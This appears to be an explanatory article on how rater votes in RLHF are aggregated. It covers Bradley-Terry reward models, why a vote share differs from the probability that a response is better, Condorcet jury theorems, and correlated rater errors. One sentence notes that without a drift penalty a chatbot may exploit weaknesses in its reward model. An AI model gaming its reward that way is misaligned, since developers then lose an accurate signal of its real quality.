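# Why the share of raters who prefer a response is a poor estimate of whether it is better

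## How rater votes train a reward model, and what a vote share might measure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and says which one is better. Developers use thousands of these votes to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any response. They then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses more often. A person who casts these votes is called a rater, though a rater may now also be an AI model.

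Raters who compare the same pair of responses often disagree, and the developer has to turn their votes into something a training program can use. One obvious choice is the vote share, the fraction of raters who preferred a given response. If seven out of ten raters prefer response A, its vote share is 0.7. The developer can then easily start to treat 0.7 as the probability that A is the better response, without noticing the change in meaning.

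### From one prompt to a trained chatbot

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The training record holds the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but not the rater's reason, so nobody can tell from it whether the rater chose GPT-4's answer for the correct name, the length or the cautious note.

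By this stage the developer has trained the chatbot on a large body of text and then on example answers that people wrote. Liu and colleagues explain that developers then turn to comparisons because people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct response to copy.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the rest of the process into four steps. Raters rank the outputs. If several raters judged the same output, the developer aggregates their answers, for instance by majority rule. The aggregated answers train the reward model, which then guides the reinforcement learning. The aggregation method determines whether the vote share is kept. Majority rule turns a vote of seven to three into a hard label, "A won", which is the same label a vote of ten to nothing would produce.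 A soft label keeps the split as a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.7.

In the last step, the chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Liu and colleagues give the usual objective as the expected reward minus a penalty, weighted by τ, for departing from how the chatbot behaved before this step. Without the penalty, the chatbot may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of getting better.

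*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had 1,819 people make 18,891 comparisons of explanations and trained a reward model on the results. During the chatbot's training, it wrote eight candidate explanations for each text, and the reward model scored every one. People then preferred the new explanations to those of an untuned model in 62.2% of 550 trials, but the new explanations often cited signs of human authorship in texts that an AI had written.

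Some teams, such as the one behind the open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026), take their rewards from an existing public reward model and add no new human labels. They rely on whatever that model's original labels measured, without seeing the votes.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

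P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, and r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap, Δ. A gap of 0 gives a chance of 0.5, a gap of 0.85 gives 0.70, and a gap of 2.2 gives 0.90. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which shares its title with the survey, points out that adding the same constant to every score changes none of these chances. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the zero of the scale is arbitrary for each prompt, so a response that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another.

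Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, list assumptions under which raters' votes follow this curve. Every response has one fixed utility. Each rater perceives that utility with a personal bias and votes for whichever response seems higher. For every pair of responses, the difference between a rater's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution. (A Gaussian distribution would instead give an older model due to the psychologist Louis Thurstone.) These strong assumptions treat all disagreement as scatter around a single shared utility, with the same amount of scatter for every pair, and they don't allow for two groups of raters who want different things. Sun and colleagues note that other assumptions lead to the same formula, and *From Approximation to Emergence* calls it a local approximation to a complex process, useful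 mainly because it yields a simple loss.

The loss is the quantity that training makes as small as possible. Write p for the model's predicted preference, σ(Δ), and t for the target. The cross-entropy loss is

L = −[t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)].

For a hard label, t = 1, this reduces to −log σ(Δ), the standard loss in the textbook. For any other target, the slope of L shows where it is lowest. The slope with respect to p is (p − t) / (p(1 − p)), and the slope of p with respect to the gap is p(1 − p), so the two multiply to give

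dL/dΔ = p − t.

Widening the gap lowers the loss when the prediction p is below the target t and raises it when p is above t, so the loss is lowest at p = t. With a target of 0.7, this happens when the gap is log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. With a target of 1, p stays below the target however wide the gap becomes, so widening the gap always lowers the loss, and only the other training examples and the limits of the training run stop the gap from growing.

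The derivation holds whatever t stands for. The model learns to predict the quantity the developer supplies, whether that is the share of a population that prefers a response or the probability that the response is correct. If someone supplies one and reads the output as the other, the error will not show up in the mathematics.

In practice, many comparisons get a single vote, so the vote share can only be 0 or 1. In reward modelling, a response is typically compared with only one other response, once. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous chatbots. It had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. A reward model trained on single votes still makes intermediate predictions, because it has to give similar scores to similar responses. If responses of a certain type win seven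 out of ten such votes, each on a different prompt, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.7 for that type. Training on a dataset without soft labels therefore still produces something like a vote share, but one pooled across prompts and people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions against treating the pooled score as a neutral "human preference", since it depends on whom the developer sampled, how they labelled and which loss the developer chose.

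### Vote share and agreement rate

Developers often check a dataset by measuring how often its raters agree with one another, a rate that is easy to confuse with a vote share. For *SocialArena* (2026), a test of language models' social intelligence, three raters each gave every sample one of four labels. All three agreed on 39.18% of the samples and all three differed on 8.29%, compared with the 6.25% and 37.50% that uniform guessing would produce. On the remaining half or so, two agreed. Any two raters therefore gave a sample the same label about 57% of the time, on average.

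The 57% describes the dataset as a whole, not any particular sample in it. Suppose that on every comparison in a dataset, 70% of a large population prefers one response. Two people drawn at random then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Now suppose that in another dataset everyone agrees on 16% of the comparisons and people split evenly on the rest. The agreement rate is 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.5, which is also 0.58, but no comparison has a vote share near 0.7. The 62.2% from the explanation experiment is a different kind of measure, one system's win rate against another over many texts.

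### What seven votes to three could measure

Suppose ten raters judge the same pair of responses and seven prefer A. What the developer learns from this depends a good deal on the pair.

In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by ChatGPT, and asks the audience which is better. There is no right answer, and Lambert says developers use preferences in exactly such cases. If seven readers out of ten prefer one of the poems, it is sensible to conclude that roughly 70% of similar readers would too. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, define their target this way, as the fraction of a population of raters who prefer one response to the other. They train a set of reward models instead of one, and aim for the share of models that favour each response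 to match that fraction.

The vote share is a sound but rough estimate of a population's taste. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that the share among m randomly drawn raters is right on average, with variance p(1 − p)/m around the true share p. For a true share of 0.7 and ten raters, the standard deviation is about 0.14. The ten raters would give A exactly seven votes only about 27% of the time, and about 15% of the time there would be no majority for A. The proof assumes that raters are drawn independently and at random from the population being studied, which may well not be true of a pool of paid crowdworkers.

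Even a perfectly measured share is consistent with different individual preferences. A 70% share for A could come from a population in which seven people in ten always choose A, or from one in which everyone wavers and picks A 70% of the time. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences produce the same shares. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that responses range from stable preferences, through weak ones that people form on the spot, to clicks that express no preference.

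In the next example, the prompt asks for 17 × 24, and seven of ten raters prefer response A, which gives 408, to response B, which gives 398. Anyone who does the multiplication can confirm that 408 is right, so the 70% vote share is not its chance of being right. Only someone who cannot check the answer needs a probability, and that probability depends on the raters. If they seldom make arithmetic mistakes, the three votes for B are probably slips, and A is almost certainly correct. If they are guessing, a seven-to-three split could easily occur by chance, and the probability that A is correct stays near one half. The vote share is 0.7 in both cases, so someone who cannot check needs the posterior probability, which is the probability that A is better given both the votes and what is known about the raters.

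*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes these two kinds of disagreement. It treats disagreement as noise when a true label exists and people miss it through inattention or unclear instructions, and as signal worth recording when the task calls on people's own beliefs and experience. Researchers should work out where their task lies between the two before deciding what to do with minority votes.

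The vote share also doesn't reliably measure how much better A is, because it reflects how easily people can detect a difference at least as much as how large the difference is. Suppose A and B both correctly explain why the moon has phases, but A is somewhat clearer, and the raters all want clarity. On the assumptions that Sun and colleagues set out, the reward gap of 0.85 is measured relative to how much the raters' biases vary. A more consistent group, whose biases vary half as much, would produce a vote share of about 0.84 for the same difference in clarity. In the extreme case, all ten raters notice a trivial improvement and vote for it unanimously.

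Developers can also ask raters how much better one response is than the other. Lambert's textbook describes scales on which raters mark a response as slightly or much better, including an eight-point scale used for early versions of Claude. According to the textbook, developers usually then discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response the rater preferred. For Llama 2, Meta used the strength in an extra term in the loss. It dropped the term for Llama 3 because it saw diminishing improvements from it after scaling.

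*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examines how far the stated strength of a preference can stand in for confidence. It uses HelpSteer3, an open dataset in which raters state strengths from 1 to 3 in favour of either response. The test hid one rater's judgement at a time and checked whether stronger judgements from the others predicted that the hidden rater would choose the same side. The paper concludes that strength is relevant, but that the test doesn't establish that the steps on the scale are equal or that the numbers work as probabilities. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) goes further and treats graded answers as probabilities for training. It relies on the assumption that the feedback is right on average, which it calls "wisdom of the crowd". This assumption is convenient, but it conflates how much better a response is with how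 likely people are to prefer it.

### What the raters are there to do

Coyne asks why a developer should defer to raters at all and finds three answers in the literature.

Raters may be an extension of the designers, applying the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. If the designers disagree with a vote, they may overrule it. Coyne places OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 in this category. Its team wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and counted it against applicants for rating work if they agreed with the team less than 75% of the time.

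Raters may instead provide evidence about something that doesn't depend on the designers, either a fact or a community's views. Anthropic's early work on a helpful and harmless assistant fits this description, since the company let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Or raters may have the authority to decide, with a representative group acting as a "mini-legislature". The developer then has a reason to follow the group's decision whether or not it is correct in any further sense.

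Each role bears on whether a yes-or-no label or a percentage is the fitting input to the reward model.

| Role of the raters | Coyne's example | Fitting input |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | Excited or neutral tone | Usually yes-or-no; a percentage can mislead |
| Evidence about facts | Whether a medication dosage is correct | Usually yes-or-no; a percentage can mislead |
| Evidence about a community's views | Whether reproducing offensive words from popular music is offensive | Percentage |
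| Authority | Whether to take a stance on who won the 2020 US election | Open; majority rule is a starting point |

The advice on community views seems right, because where people's views vary, the developer wants to know how they are spread. On facts, Coyne appeals to the idea, which goes back to Condorcet, that the majority of a competent group is likely to be correct. If 70% of raters call a dosage correct, a target of 0.7 could make the reward model less certain than the evidence warrants. But a yes-or-no label can make it too certain, because it treats a vote of six to five the same as a vote of eleven to nothing. Coyne considers two inputs, the verdict and the percentage of votes, but the cross-entropy loss accepts a posterior probability just as readily. The scheme also doesn't account for how much better one response is than the other.

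Real comparisons also seldom fit a single row of the table. The answer about the South African president was factually better, but it also differed in length and caution, and a single vote covers all three differences. Coyne recommends that developers split the judgement into separate dimensions and build a pipeline suited to each, while accepting that this takes more computation.

### Which quantity training needs

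It also matters how the developer uses the scores. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of several responses needs only the right order, and Sun and colleagues argue that this is all a reward model has to provide for such purposes. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty also uses the size of the gap between scores. The chatbot that maximises that objective has its original odds of writing A over B multiplied by e^(Δ/τ). For a vote share of 0.7, the multiplier is 7/3 with a penalty weight of 1 and nearly 4,800 with a weight of 0.1. In effect, the algorithm uses the gap as an amount of improvement to trade against drift, whether the 0.7 came from divided taste in poems, slips in arithmetic or a faint difference in clarity. The choice of target may therefore alter the trained chatbot.

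For each kind of prompt, we need to know which of the three quantities training requires and whether the vote share provides it. The vote share is at least an estimate of the right quantity when the question is taste in poems. For the arithmetic answer, we also need to know how accurate the raters are, and we can't determine that from a seven-to-three vote on a single pair.

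## What jury theorems say when raters judge independently

Someone who can't check whether 17 × 24 is 408 has to combine the seven-to-three vote with whatever they know about the raters. The French mathematician Condorcet studied the same problem in 1785, using jurors who vote on whether a defendant is guilty. His results rest on strong assumptions, but where those hold, we can calculate the probability that the majority chose the better response and compare it with the vote share.

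### Condorcet's theorem and why it holds

Condorcet's theorem assumes that one of the two responses is better by a standard that doesn't depend on the vote, that every rater has the same probability p, above one half, of choosing it, and that the raters err independently. Independence means that once we know which response is better, learning that one rater chose wrongly doesn't change the chance that another did. Raters who share a misconception break this assumption. If the assumptions hold and the number of raters is odd, a larger panel is more likely to have a correct majority than a smaller one, and the probability approaches 1 as the panel grows.

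The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the raters to repeated tosses of a coin that is biased towards the truth. If each rater has a probability p = 0.7 of being correct, the fraction of correct votes settles near 0.7 as votes accumulate, by the law of large numbers. Since this is well above one half, the majority is almost certainly correct.

That argument covers very large panels. For small ones, *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Shteingart, Marom and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof that every additional pair of raters helps. Two new raters can change the outcome only if the existing majority leads by a single vote. They may both be wrong and overturn a correct majority, or both be right and correct a wrong one. Suppose the existing panel is one rater, and all three raters have an accuracy of 0.7. The new pair overturns a correct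 verdict with probability 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.063 and corrects a wrong one with probability 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.147. The panel's accuracy therefore rises by 0.084, from 0.70 to 0.784. For a panel of any odd size whose raters each have accuracy p, the new pair is p/(1 − p) times as likely to correct a wrong majority as to overturn a correct one, so it improves the panel whenever p is above one half.

With p = 0.7, a majority vote of five raters has an accuracy of 0.84, and a vote of thirteen has 0.94. Accuracy rises much more slowly when raters are only a little better than chance. At p = 0.55, a vote of 101 raters reaches only about 0.84.

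The theorem doesn't apply to the goldfish poems, because neither poem is the right answer. But the right answer doesn't have to be a hard fact like the product of two numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a standard that people constructed also works, as long as it existed before the vote. A developer's written guidelines on tone could therefore make one response "better" in the sense the theorem requires, even if another developer would have written different guidelines.

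### The probability after a particular vote

Condorcet's theorem gives the probability, before anyone votes, that the majority will be right. A developer who already has the votes needs to know how likely response A is to be better, given that seven raters chose it and three didn't. *On the significance of the absolute margin* (List, 2004) derives this probability from Bayes' rule.

Let r be the prior probability that A is better, meaning the probability before we see any votes. Suppose h raters vote for A and k vote for B. The probability of that result is

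C × p^h × (1 − p)^k if A is better, and

C × (1 − p)^h × p^k if B is better.

C is the number of ways to choose which h of the raters vote for A, and it is the same in both lines. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, so C cancels:

posterior odds for A = r/(1 − r) × (p/(1 − p))^(h − k).

Each vote for B also cancels one vote for A, which leaves only the margin, m = h − k. Written as a probability, the result is

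P(A is better, given the votes) = r p^m / (r p^m + (1 − r)(1 − p)^m).

The posterior probability depends only on the raters' accuracy, the prior and the margin, so for a given margin, the number of raters and the vote share don't affect it. Condorcet's version of this formula omits r, which amounts to assuming that both answers are equally likely to be correct before any votes are counted.

List illustrates the result with two juries. In one, all 12 jurors vote "guilty". In the other, 507 vote "guilty" and 493 vote "innocent". The divided jury has the larger margin, 14 votes rather than 12, although the unanimous verdict looks far more convincing. If each juror has an accuracy of 0.55 and the prior is even, the unanimous jury is right with probability 0.92 and the divided one with probability 0.94. Readers have reason to doubt this conclusion if nobody knows how accurate the jurors are.

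The margin we need depends heavily on the raters' accuracy. List calculates that 99% certainty with an even prior requires a margin of 3 if accuracy is 0.9, 12 if it is 0.6, and 115 if it is 0.51.

The probability that a response is better also depends on the prior. Suppose B comes from a much stronger chatbot, which gives the better answer nine times in ten. If raters with an accuracy of 0.7 vote seven to three for A, the probability that A is better is 0.77. With an even prior, it would be 0.97. In List's courtroom version, only one defendant in a thousand is guilty and the jurors have an accuracy of 0.6. Guilty votes must then outnumber innocent votes by at least 29 for the probability of guilt to reach 99%. A unanimous jury of 29 meets that threshold, but so does a jury of 600 with 315 guilty votes, a share of just 52.5%.

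### Comparing the share with the posterior

A vote share works as a probability only if it is calibrated. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) explains what this means for multiple-choice questions. Suppose the leading answer gets 60 of 100 votes on each of twenty questions, and 80 of 100 on each of another twenty. If the shares are perfectly calibrated, the leading answer is correct on 12 questions in the first group and 16 in the second.

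Now apply the margin formula to votes between two responses, with p = 0.7 and an even prior.

| Votes for A and B | Vote share of A | Margin | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 7 to 3 | 0.70 | 4 | 0.97 |
| 52 to 48 | 0.52 | 4 | 0.97 |
| 70 to 30 | 0.70 | 40 | Almost 1 |

When there is only one rater, as is usually the case in reward modelling, the share overstates the probability that A is better. One vote for A gives it a share of 1.00, although the rater is wrong three times in ten. For the larger panels, the share understates the probability, and the gap is wide when the vote is 52 to 48.

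The formula also shows how much information a majority label discards. If thirteen raters vote and the developer records only that A won, the probability that A is better is 0.94. If the developer also records the count, the probability is 0.70 after a vote of seven to six and almost 1 after thirteen to nothing.

The vote share can match the posterior probability by accident. If ten raters each have an accuracy of 0.55 instead of 0.7, a vote of seven to three for A means that A is better with probability 0.69. A vote of six to four gives 0.60 and eight to two gives 0.77, so a developer who checked the shares against known answers would find them quite well calibrated over this range. This match depends on the number of raters. With a hundred raters of the same accuracy, a vote of 70 to 30 would give a probability of 0.9997.

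The reward gap depends heavily on whether training targets the vote share or the posterior probability that A is better. Shteingart and colleagues write the evidence from a vote as a logarithm, equal to the margin times log(p/(1 − p)). With an even prior, this is also the log odds that A is better, and so the reward gap that training aims for when the posterior is the target. With p = 0.7, that gap is about 3.4 for a vote of seven to three and about 34 for 70 to 30, whereas targeting the vote share of 0.7 gives a gap of 0.85 in both cases. A gap of 34 could still come from a trivial correction, which reinforcement learning would treat as an enormous improvement.

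List (2003), in *What is special about the proportion?*, looks for conditions under which the posterior depends on the share and not on the size of the panel. If the other premises stay in place, this happens only when each rater's accuracy falls as the panel grows, following the formula p(n) = 1/(1 + e^(−k/n)) for some constant k. This is an odd requirement. If k is about 2.1, so that a share of 0.7 gives a posterior of 0.7, a rater working alone would have an accuracy of 0.89, a member of a ten-person panel 0.55, and a member of a hundred-person panel barely more than 0.5. Even then the share wouldn't equal the probability in general, because a unanimous vote would give a posterior of 0.89.

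List suggests that accuracy might fall in larger juries because jurors try less hard when their own votes matter less, but doesn't claim that accuracy follows this curve. That explanation seems unlikely to apply to raters who work separately and don't know how many others are judging the same comparison. List also proves that accuracy on this curve falls too quickly for Condorcet's theorem to hold, so a developer can't rely on both the theorem and the share.

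### Why accurate panels look divided

As a panel grows, the share of raters who vote for the better response approaches p, the accuracy of a single rater, while the probability that the majority is right approaches 1. A developer who reads a share of 0.7 as the majority's chance of being right has therefore mistaken one rater's accuracy for the panel's.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often this will make a good panel look unreliable. They have in mind a user who puts the same question to several AI models, but the mathematics is the same for human raters. They call a panel visibly divided if at least two members vote on each side, so a lone dissenter doesn't count. For K independent raters with accuracy p, and q = 1 − p, the probability of visible division is

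1 − q^(K−1)(Kp + q) − p^(K−1)(Kq + p).

The subtracted terms are the probabilities that at most one rater is right and that at most one is wrong. With twenty raters whose accuracy is 0.9, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the panel is divided about 61% of the time. With fourteen raters at 0.7, the majority is right in about 94% of cases and the panel is divided in about 95%. Both happen in 89% of cases, so division alone is poor evidence that the majority is wrong.

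Sasahara and colleagues also find a threshold at an accuracy of p = 0.8. Below it, visible division eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority as the panel grows. This first happens at six raters if p is 0.6 and at fourteen if p is 0.7. At 0.8 or above it never happens. The threshold exists because the chance of near-unanimity falls roughly as p^K, while the chance of a wrong majority falls roughly as (4pq)^(K/2). These fall at the same rate when p² = 4pq, so p = 4q, which gives p = 0.8.

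The count is still useful. A panel of fourteen raters with p = 0.7 has a 94% chance of being right before it votes, but an 84% chance after a vote of eight to six. Sasahara and colleagues therefore consider some loss of trust reasonable after a narrow vote. The margin formula gives the size of that loss, and 84% is still far above the vote share of 57%.

### When raters recognise one answer more easily

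So far a vote for A has counted as much as a vote for B. List shows that this depends on raters being equally good at recognising either answer. Jurors may find it easier to recognise innocence than guilt, and many medical tests are better at detecting a disease than at ruling it out.

Suppose chatbot response A is long and confident and response B is short. When A is better, 80% of raters choose it. When B is better, only 60% choose B, because the other 40% are impressed by A's length. Raters do better than chance in both cases, and we can still assume that they judge independently.

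A vote for A is now twice as likely if A is better than if B is (0.8 against 0.4). A vote for B is three times as likely if B is better than if A is (0.6 against 0.2). Since a vote for B is stronger evidence, equal numbers of votes no longer cancel. With an even prior, the odds for A are 2^h / 3^k. Here are three votes with the same margin of 4:

| Votes for A and B | Vote share of A | Probability that A is better |
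|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 7 to 3 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 12 to 8 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

In the last row, B is probably better even though A has the majority. A should get about 80% of the votes if it is better and about 40% if B is better. Its actual 60% is halfway between, and the result favors B because each vote for B is stronger evidence than each vote for A.

List proves the general result for a fixed margin in A's favour. As equal numbers of votes are added to both sides, the probability that A is better falls towards 0 if raters recognise A more easily than B, and rises towards 1 if they recognise B more easily. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift (2025)* gives a formula for the number of votes A needs to become the more probable answer, which grows with the size of the panel. In the example above, A needs more than about 61% of the votes, so the share does help to decide between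 the responses. But the share isn't the probability that A is better, because with 61% of the votes A is about as likely to be worse as better.

### When accuracy is unknown or varies

The formula requires a known value of p, which a developer may not have measured. Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, argue that when p is unknown, the vote itself is evidence of how accurate the jurors are. They compare a ten-person jury that votes unanimously for guilt with a hundred-person jury that votes 56 to 44. By the margin formula, the larger jury is more reliable because its margin is 12 votes rather than 10. But the unanimous vote suggests that the question was easy, while the 56 to 44 split suggests that the jurors could hardly tell.

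Romeijn and Atkinson treat every accuracy between 0.5 and 1 as equally likely before the vote, then update on the result. The unanimous jury is then right with probability 0.9995 and the divided one with probability 0.884. This supports the intuition that List's example goes against, at least where nobody knows the jurors' accuracy. Applied to ratings, the same method gives 0.89 for a seven-to-three vote and only 0.65 for 52 to 48, whereas the margin formula with p = 0.7 gives 0.97 for both. A share of 0.7 still doesn't mean a probability of 0.7, and the same share is still stronger evidence when it comes from a larger panel. The method does assume that accuracy is never below one half, which is a strong assumption for difficult comparisons.

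Raters' average accuracy across a dataset doesn't fully determine how often the majority is right, because some comparisons are harder than others. Sasahara and colleagues consider fourteen raters with an average accuracy of 0.7. If their accuracy is 0.7 on every item, the majority is right 94% of the time. If it is 0.89 on half the items and 0.51 on the other half, the average is the same but the majority is right only 76% of the time. Majority voting adds little on the easy items, where a single rater is already good, and almost nothing on the hard ones.

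If raters are right less than half the time on some comparisons, adding raters can make the majority vote less accurate. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) finds that the accuracy of a majority vote over repeated answers from language models can rise at first and then fall as the number of answers grows. Suppose raters have an accuracy of 0.7 on half the comparisons and 0.45 on the rest. One rater is right 57.5% of the time, a panel of 17 about 65%, and a panel of 101 about 58%. With still more raters, accuracy falls towards 50%, because large panels get nearly all the easier comparisons right and nearly all the harder ones wrong.

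The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of Condorcet's theorem that allows for misleading cases. A rater's accuracy may fall below one half in some cases, provided that it exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. For instance, an accuracy of 0.6 must be at least as common as an accuracy of 0.4. Larger panels then do at least as well as smaller ones, but instead of approaching 1, their accuracy approaches the fraction of cases in which raters are better than chance, plus half the fraction in which they are exactly at chance.

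This limit also affects whether the share is calibrated. Suppose raters have an accuracy of 0.8 on four comparisons in five and 0.2 on the fifth. A very large panel will divide about 80 to 20 every time, and its majority will be right 80% of the time, so the vote share equals the probability that the majority is right. Now suppose accuracy is 0.2 on only one comparison in twenty and 0.8 on the rest. The panel still divides about 80 to 20 every time, but its majority is right 95% of the time. The votes look the same in both datasets, so a developer can tell them apart only by checking some of the comparisons against known correct answers.

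## What happens when raters make the same mistakes

Suppose a prompt asks whether a tenant can end a lease early. Response A gives the wrong advice and cites a court case that doesn't exist. Response B gives the right advice and cites nothing. Ten raters who have never met each have three minutes and follow guidelines that favor answers with sources. None of them is a lawyer or has time to look up the case, so most choose A. If nine raters fall for the invented case, we should expect the tenth to fall for it too. Under Condorcet's assumption of independence, the nine raters' mistakes would not make the tenth's more likely.

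### Why separate raters err together

"Jury Theorems," Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warns against confusing causal independence with probabilistic independence. Votes are causally independent if no voter influences another, which a secret ballot or a separate screen for each rater can achieve. Condorcet assumed probabilistic independence, which fails whenever something affects several voters at once, even if no voter influences another.

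Jurors can make the same mistake because they hear the same witness reports, share a language and concepts, and sit through the same noise or heat. Chatbot raters see the same two responses, follow the same guidelines, work under the same time limit, and often have the same gaps in knowledge. If one rater votes wrongly, that is evidence that something they share is misleading, which makes it more likely that other raters are wrong too. Keeping raters apart stops them from copying one another, but they still read the same text under the same conditions.

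### Shared evidence limits what a majority can achieve

In Condorcet's model, each vote depends directly on the truth, as if every juror had found a separate clue at the crime scene. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that real jurors all hear the same evidence. In their model, the truth affects the evidence, and the evidence affects the votes. Given the evidence, the votes are independent of one another and of the truth.

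Raters' evidence is the prompt, the two responses and whatever they can check in the time they have. Dietrich and List imagine an ideal observer who interprets this evidence as well as anyone could, without knowing the truth. They define a juror's competence, p, as the probability that the juror votes as the ideal observer would, and assume it is above one half. The evidence is misleading if even the ideal observer gets the answer wrong. Their example is an innocent person's hair, blown to the crime scene by the wind. The invented court case may be another, since even a perfectly careful reader who couldn't look it up might choose response A.

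Dietrich and List then prove that as a jury grows, the probability that its majority agrees with the ideal observer approaches 1, so the probability that the majority is correct approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. Adding raters corrects for individual misreadings of the two responses, but it can't supply information that none of the raters has. In earlier models of dependent jurors, such as those in which some jurors follow an opinion leader, accuracy usually still approached 1, as Condorcet concluded, but more slowly.

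We can also calculate the probability that A is better after a particular vote. Let q be the probability that the evidence isn't misleading, and assume that it is the same whichever response is better and that the prior is even. Let s be the probability that the margin formula gives for A. In this model s is only the probability that the ideal observer would choose A. Dietrich and List's formula then simplifies to

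P(A is better, given the votes) = q s + (1 − q)(1 − s).

Response A is better if the ideal observer would choose it and the evidence is sound, or if the ideal observer would choose B and the evidence is misleading. Suppose each rater agrees with the ideal observer with probability p = 0.7, and seven of ten raters prefer A. The probability s that the ideal observer would choose A is then 0.967. If the evidence is sound with probability q = 0.8, the two cases have probabilities of 0.774 and 0.007, so the probability that A is better is about 0.78.

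| Votes for A and B | Vote share of A | Probability that A is better, independent raters | Probability that A is better, shared evidence with q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 7 to 3 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 52 to 48 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 10 to 0 | 1.00 | Almost 1 | Just under 0.80 |
| 70 to 30 | 0.70 | Almost 1 | Just under 0.80 |

No vote can raise the probability above 0.8, because s never quite reaches 1. Dietrich and List point out that if a court requires 95% certainty and the evidence can't support that much, even a unanimous verdict from ten million jurors isn't enough to convict.

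The limit also depends on the prior. Suppose again that B comes from a much stronger chatbot, which gives the better answer nine times in ten. With q = 0.8, even a unanimous vote for A from a very large panel leaves only a 31% chance that A is better. With independent raters, a seven-to-three vote for A was enough to make that chance 77%.

Shared evidence also limits the reward gap. A training target of 0.8 corresponds to a gap of about 1.4, so a vote of 70 to 30 justifies a gap of at most 1.4, compared with 34 if the raters were independent.

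However, q is hard to determine. A developer who checks individual raters against known answers will find that they are right 62% of the time, as in the first row of the table. If the developer puts 0.62 into the margin formula, a vote of seven to three gives 0.88 and a vote of 70 to 30 gives almost 1. Both figures are too high. The developer can't detect this from the votes alone and has to check the majority's answers as well.

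### The tension between independence and competence

Dietrich and List assume that raters are better than chance at interpreting any evidence they might see. This may not hold if most raters lack the same piece of knowledge, because they may then misread evidence that an expert would interpret correctly.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a more general difficulty. Votes become independent only if we hold fixed everything that affects several voters at once, but in some of the resulting situations, voters are usually wrong. Suppose raters have an accuracy of 0.7 on four comparisons in five, but 0.3 on the fifth, where one response contains a convincing false citation.

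Across all comparisons, raters are right 62% of the time, which is better than chance, but they aren't independent. If one rater gets a comparison wrong, the chance that another got it right falls from 62% to 55%, because the comparison is more likely to be one with a false citation. If we separate comparisons with a false citation from those without, raters can be independent within each group, but they are worse than chance on the comparisons with a false citation.

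Condorcet's theorem needs both assumptions at once. They are hard to satisfy together on real questions because people are presumably right more often than not in general, but wrong more often than not about some specific kinds of question. Dietrich and Spiekermann stress that the two assumptions don't contradict each other logically.

### How many independent raters a panel is worth

One way to measure shared error is to ask how many independent raters would be as informative as the panel we have. A formula from survey sampling, which the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965, gives an answer. Let φ be the correlation between two raters' errors, averaged over all pairs. It is 0 if one rater's mistakes tell us nothing about another's, and 1 if the two always err on the same comparisons. The effective number of raters in a panel of k is

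n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The formula comes from the variance of the fraction of raters who are wrong. For k independent raters of equal accuracy, this variance is v/k, where v is the variance for a single rater. Correlation between their errors multiplies this variance by 1 + (k − 1)φ. The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters that would give the same variance.

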